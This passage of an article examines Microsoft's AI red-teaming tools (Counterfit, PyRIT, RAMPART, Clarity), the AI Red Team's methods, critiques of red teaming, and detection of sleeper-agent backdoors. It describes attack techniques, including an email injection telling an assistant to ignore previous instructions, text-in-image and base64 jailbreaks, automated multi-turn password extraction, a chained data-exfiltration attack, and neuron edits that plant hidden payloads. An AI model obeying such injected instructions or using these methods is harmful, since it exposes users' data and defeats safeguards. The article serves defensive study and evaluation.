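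Work on Counterfit seems to have stopped later that year. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists the last code change as October 4, 2023, with 24 issues still open. That record dates from March 2025, so it would miss any later changes. But the project page still shows version 1.1.0 and gives installation instructions for Python 3.8, which has had no security updates since 2024.

### PyRIT and generative AI

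By then, Microsoft's testers were spending much of their time on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. In February 2024 Microsoft wrote that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but "did not meet our needs" for these systems. It gave three main reasons:

- The testers had to look for harmful or inaccurate content as well as security flaws.
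- The same input could produce different outputs each time.
- The systems were built in many different ways, from standalone chatbots to features inside other products.

Old methods such as HopSkipJump are poorly suited to chatbots. HopSkipJump assumes that a model gives each input one of a few labels, and the same one each time. A chatbot replies in free text, and someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful. There is also no obvious boundary to search for between requests the chatbot refuses and those it answers.

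Microsoft's replacement was PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. Like Counterfit, it grew out of one-off scripts, which the red team had started writing in 2022. It had five parts at its launch:

- The *target* is the system under test, such as a chatbot or a model that the tester reaches over the internet.
- The *dataset* holds the prompts to try. These can be fixed prompts, including well-known jailbreaks, or templates that PyRIT fills in with different kinds of harm.
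- The *attack strategy* determines how the conversation goes. A single-turn strategy sends one prompt and scores the reply. A multi-turn strategy uses the score to choose what to send next, and continues until it reaches the tester's goal.
- The *scorer* judges each reply. It can be an ordinary classifier, a content filter or another language model.
- The *memory* stores the prompts and replies so that the tester can study them later.

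For example, a tester might want a chatbot to reveal a secret password. PyRIT sends a first request, the chatbot refuses, and the scorer marks the attempt as a failure. PyRIT then uses another language model to write a new request based on the refusal. One of PyRIT's first demonstrations used this approach to play Gandalf, an online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot.

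Microsoft has published one figure for the time that PyRIT saves. In a test of one of its Copilot assistants, the red team chose one category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in "hours instead of weeks". Microsoft didn't report how many of the replies were harmful, how often the scorer was wrong, or whether a skilled person would have found the same problems with a few dozen well-chosen prompts. The comparison also favors PyRIT, because a team working by hand would probably not have tried thousands of prompts.

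Microsoft says that PyRIT doesn't replace manual testing and is best used to find areas that deserve a closer look. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), its staff report that PyRIT let them move from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation. This is better evidence of PyRIT's value than the figure of hours because it concerns their work as a whole, but it is still the developers' own assessment.

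In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its service for developing AI applications, under the name AI Red Teaming Agent (Microsoft, 2025). *PyRIT Valuta*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 1.0.0 to July 24, 2026, and counts about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to September 30. By early December the current version was 1.2.1. PyRIT now includes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, and connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to the package's page (Microsoft, *PyRIT*).

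Rubinlake reports that Microsoft's documentation warns of false positives when a language model does PyRIT's scoring, and advises companies not to let the tool's results block a software release automatically.

### RAMPART and Clarity

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft released two more open-source tools, both for engineers who build AI agents. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that PyRIT is mainly for security researchers who examine a finished system, while RAMPART lets engineers run similar attacks during development. RAMPART is built on PyRIT, and its most developed tests cover prompt injection through documents, emails and other material an agent reads.

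To use RAMPART, an engineer writes a test that describes a situation, such as an agent summarizing an email that contains hidden instructions, and specifies what the agent must not do. RAMPART runs the test and returns a pass or a fail. The test can run automatically whenever someone changes the agent's code, and a failure can block the change. If the red team finds a flaw, engineers can turn it into a test that detects the flaw if it returns.

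Rubinlake advises against using PyRIT as this kind of automatic barrier, but RAMPART avoids part of the scoring problem because its tests can check what the agent did, such as whether it sent an email. That is easier to establish than whether a reply was harmful.

An agent may still behave differently from one run to the next, so RAMPART can repeat a test and require a certain share of safe results. Microsoft's example is an action that must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs. That would be a low standard for a serious attack. If an injected instruction works one time in five, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends five emails has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A small number of runs can also mislead, because an agent that is safe only 70 percent of the time would pass a ten-run test at the 80 percent level about 38 percent of the time.

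Clarity is for an earlier stage, before anyone has written code. It takes a team through questions about what they plan to build and why. In Microsoft's example, a team wants to let several people edit a document at once, and one question is whether the editors need to see each other's changes live or only need to be sure that nobody loses work. Several AI reviewers then look for ways the design could fail, including security problems and human error. Clarity saves the answers and decisions as text files alongside the code, and prompts the team to revisit them when the plan changes.

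Microsoft built Clarity because the most expensive safety failures it sees "almost always trace back to design mistakes" made before any attacker was involved. For instance, a team might give an agent access to a tool without working out what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds the problem, much of the system may need rebuilding. Microsoft published no test results for Clarity or RAMPART with the announcement, so the case for both still rests on the company's experience.

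## The AI Red Team

PyRIT's developers belong to Microsoft's AI Red Team, a standing group that attacks the company's AI products before release. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who co-wrote the 2019 failure taxonomy and the 2020 survey, founded the team. His April 2025 column for SC Media, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, dates the founding to 2018, as Microsoft does, but CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) dates it to 2019. The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teams, and its mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. Few people did this work at the time.

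It is unclear how the AI Red Team related to Azure Trustworthy ML, the group that helped attack Microsoft's own Azure service. Neither Siva Kumar's column nor Microsoft's 2023 account of the team mentions that group. The Azure Red Team also took part in the exercise, so several groups probably shared the early work.

### From detectors to chatbots

At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and tried evasion attacks on classical models, such as the malware detectors in MLSEC. The team got access to GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Siva Kumar writes in the SC Media column that the team's tools, taxonomy and procedures did not work on the new model, and that "we had to start all over again".

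Microsoft wrote in 2023 that AI red teaming now covered harmful content, such as text that glorifies violence, as well as security flaws. This included cases where ordinary users come across such content by accident, which the team considers probably worse than the same output going to someone who worked to get it. A security engineer can't easily judge whether a chatbot has given good advice to a grieving person or useful advice to someone making a biological weapon, so the team hired specialists in fields such as social psychology and bioweapons. By 2025 its members spoke 17 languages.

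Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in February 2023, was an early test of the new approach. According to Microsoft, dozens of its specialists in security and responsible AI put hundreds of hours into testing it before release, and other experts had already tested GPT-4 by itself. Microsoft says it added safeguards based on their findings, which it didn't publish. The ATLAS case studies nevertheless include Bing Chat as a target.

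The range of the team's work has kept growing. In Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, team member Tori Westerhoff says the team sees everything from single product features to the most capable models, known as frontier models. The tests now include situations in which people lose control of an AI system.

### How the team describes an attack

The team breaks every attack down into the same five parts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, its January 2025 paper, explains them using the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's emails. A scammer emails the user and uses hidden text to tell the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link.

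| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole product under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the team is imitating | The scammer |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the methods used, labelled from ATT&CK and ATLAS where possible | Prompt injection through an email |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The language model struggles to tell instructions from the text it is supposed to summarize |
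| Impact | The resulting harm | Stolen data or malicious software, depending on the link |

The actor doesn't have to be an attacker. In one operation, team members played a person in distress who turned to a chatbot for help, over many conversations. When the team plans an operation, it starts from the impact and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. This keeps the team from spending time on clever attacks that would do little damage.

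The team only finds the flaws, and each product's engineers have to fix them. One weakness may need several fixes. For the email assistant, the engineers might filter incoming messages and train the model to rank its operator's instructions above anything in an email.

EchoLeak, the flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, was of this kind. Siva Kumar wrote in April of that year that the team had tested every flagship Copilot, so it had very probably tested this one. The team also knew this kind of attack well, yet a version of it still worked. Outsiders can't tell whether the testers missed it, the engineers' fix was incomplete, or someone changed the product after the test.

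### What the team learned from 100 products

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. These included models that customers reach through the cloud and systems built around a model, including copilots, plugins and features of larger applications. The paper describes five operations in some detail, and in most of them the attack was simple.

In one test, the team examined a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the tester wrote the request on top of an image. The developers had evidently trained it to be careful with typed text and had paid less attention to text in images.

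Another operation targeted an AI video-processing service that used an old version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a file crafted to make the service send requests to machines on the company's internal network, which outsiders can't normally reach. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. As in the Azure exercise, the weakness was in ordinary software rather than the model, so testing the model alone would have missed it.

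The team also combined both kinds of weakness. In one operation, it used prompts in languages rare in training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions. Running the script gave the team private user data.

More capable models can be easier to attack. A large model may understand a harmful request written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, while a small model can't. When the team tested Phi-3, a family of Microsoft language models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which the paper suggests may also make them easier to jailbreak. In the SC Media column, Siva Kumar makes the stronger claim that smaller models are typically safer. Neither the paper nor the column gives figures, and a small model that resists jailbreaks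 because it misunderstands them would presumably lose that protection as it improved.

The paper gives no success rates for its attacks. In one operation, the team gave an image generator prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss", 50 times each, and recorded by hand the gender of the people in the pictures. The paper prints four sample images but no totals, though the team must have had them. In another operation, the team jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software to make a system that could try to talk people into a scam. This showed that someone could build such a system with available tools, but not that it would fool anyone.

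Success rates matter because a jailbreak that works half the time is a much bigger problem than one that works once in ten thousand attempts, and a reader of the paper can't tell which kind the team found.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The paper's second lesson is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". A *gradient* describes how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient and use it to alter the input in the most effective direction. HopSkipJump, the attack in Counterfit, estimates a similar direction from the model's labels. GCG, a well-known gradient method for attacking chatbots, searches for a string of odd-looking characters that makes a model comply when added to a forbidden request.

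Researchers have given gradient methods a lot of attention, but the team found that simple methods often worked just as well, and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. Siva Kumar reports in the SC Media column that the team searched forums on Reddit, Discord, 4chan and elsewhere and found no computed strings in circulation, though handwritten jailbreaks such as "Do Anything Now" were widespread. This is good evidence about amateurs, who share their tricks, but professional criminals would have every reason to keep a working method secret.

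For evidence from outside Microsoft, the team relies on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Its co-author Hyrum Anderson started MLSEC with Zoltan Balazs. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for the keyword "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

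They then obtained records from a security company whose software detects phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 that it could not classify with confidence to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to collect 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were crude. In 25 cases the phishers had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they had blurred the logo and in 20 they had cropped it. Some pages had no logo. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in images.

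*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* says these pages "successfully evaded" the detector, which is slightly too strong, since the detector had flagged them for a human to check. The sample is therefore skewed toward less successful attacks. An attacker who used gradients well would try to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure how anyone made a given page, and when they presented the work in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

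The study also describes Facebook's defences against spam, which are a reason to expect simple attacks. Before any model examines a post's content, other layers check whether a program is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it is behaving like a spammer's. Attackers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. An attack like HopSkipJump, which sends thousands of similar queries, would probably fail at the first layer.

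The study's third source is MLSEC. The organizers gave Apruzzese and colleagues the timing of entries in the 2021 phishing track. The two winners from Kaspersky used 320 queries and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The person in third place used 608 but finished on day 12. The fourth team to get a perfect score used 9,982, apparently by automating the work, which probably took little human effort. The winners ranked first under the contest's rules because they used the fewest queries, but their attack may have been among the most time-consuming.

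The researchers calculate that the winners took eight times as long as the person in third place. Two people working for 42 days is seven times as many person-days as one person working for 12, and even that is a rough guide, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, an attack takes time and skill as well as queries, which are easy to count and which MLSEC used to rank tied contestants. The Kaspersky team had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, and switched to careful editing by hand only after seeing how few queries the leader had used.

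Later research has mostly accepted the study's conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites the study as showing that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but doesn't test the finding again. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a gradient method and defends the choice by arguing that a real attacker might do a similar search without calculating gradients, by making random changes and keeping the ones that work. On this view, gradients are useful to defenders because they quickly find weak points that an attacker would find slowly.

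The study attributes all this to cost. It quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is the engineering needed to produce many varied attacks that don't share an obvious mark, not calculating an adversarial input. Berlin said this in 2022, and AI coding agents have since made such engineering much cheaper. Attackers may therefore adopt more sophisticated methods. The team's advice to test simple attacks first depends on current costs, so the team will need to review it from time to time.

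The study is also about detectors, so it doesn't support the second half of the team's version of the study's slogan, "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer". The support for that half comes from the team's own extensive experience with language models. The few real frauds in ATLAS, which involved wigs and animated photographs, fit the same pattern.

### The charge of security theater

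*Security theater* means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) apply the term to the way companies and governments present red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, examined six exercises, including Microsoft's work on Bing Chat. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers published examples of what they had found in three of the exercises, but not in the one on Bing Chat. The researchers add that some early work on Bing Chat was closer to open-ended exploration of the model's abilities than to a stress test.

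No one withheld a model, but developers may have fixed the worst problems before release. Feffer and colleagues point out that the public often couldn't tell whether they had. They also suspect that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to block it. They don't reject red teaming, which in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed.

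Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red teams look for flaws in a model and neglect the product, its users and the organization around it. They also think testing starts too late, because a red team should ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all, and testing something already built misses the purpose. They write that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks each finding and verifies the fix.

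Part of this doesn't apply to Microsoft's team, which tests whole products, as the FFmpeg case shows, and has tested models in several languages. The team also makes modest claims about its work. It distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, in which testers give many models the same fixed set of questions and compare the scores. Red teaming can discover harms that nobody has defined yet, which a benchmark can't measure. But a red team's findings don't add up to a safety score, and Microsoft's team doesn't present them as one.

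The team also does not think the work can ever be finished. The paper cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so. The realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them. For Phi-3, the team pursued this by repeatedly attacking the models and having the developers improve them between rounds.

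Siva Kumar is less careful in the SC Media column, writing that before a model's release "we ensure it cannot inadvertently" produce, for example, a recipe for spreading botulinum toxin through the air. This assurance is hard to reconcile with the theoretical result, and is the kind Feffer and colleagues had in mind. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) likewise observes that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed, which calms the public, governments and investors.

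The complaint about disclosure stands despite the team's modesty. The team's paper explains its methods better than most companies have, but it leaves out success rates, what the operations cost, and how many of the flaws the engineers fixed. Most of the case studies don't name the product. The team also works for Microsoft, whose products it tests. None of this means the testing is poor, and the flaws the paper describes are real ones that an attacker could have used. But it leaves customers to take Microsoft's word for how much safer the products became.

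### Outside testers

On May 5, 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Both agreements include testing Microsoft's most advanced models for risks to national security and public safety. The American partners will also help develop shared methods and datasets for attacking AI systems, so that testers can reproduce each other's results. The British institute will study how well safeguards work and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations.

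Government testers don't depend on Microsoft for their salaries, and they have knowledge of weapons and national security that a company lacks. But the announcement doesn't give either institute the power to stop a release, and it commits Microsoft only to sharing what it learns, not to publishing the results of individual tests.

On July 27 the team launched the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledges that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organizations and that no internal team has all the expertise needed. One part of EXTRA is a network of specialists who will join the team's operations where it lacks knowledge of a language, region or technical field. The other is a set of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Because the gifts are unrestricted, Microsoft can't direct the research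 towards its own products. The announcement doesn't give their size, so it's hard to judge how much independent research they will pay for.

The team has continued its own research. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on a year of red teaming and adds seven entries to its list of ways AI agents can fail. They include attacks through the outside software an agent relies on and attacks that replace the agent's goal with the attacker's.

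### Models with hidden backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model, often by poisoning its training data. The model acts normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Red teaming with prompts is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the testers would have to guess the trigger. The danger is greatest for organizations that download models from strangers. When Microsoft announced the American agreement in May 2026, it said the joint work would build on the AI Red Team's research and tools for detecting compromised models at scale.

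In November, Microsoft Research, a separate part of the company, reported in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, could turn a capable AI agent into a "sleeper agent" with a hidden payload. An attacker could do this to a finished model, so a company that had checked its training data would still be at risk. The researchers also found that frontier AI agents could detect the tampering by looking for unusual changes in the model's weights. This check requires access to the weights, so customers who use a model only through a supplier's service would have to rely on the supplier to do it.
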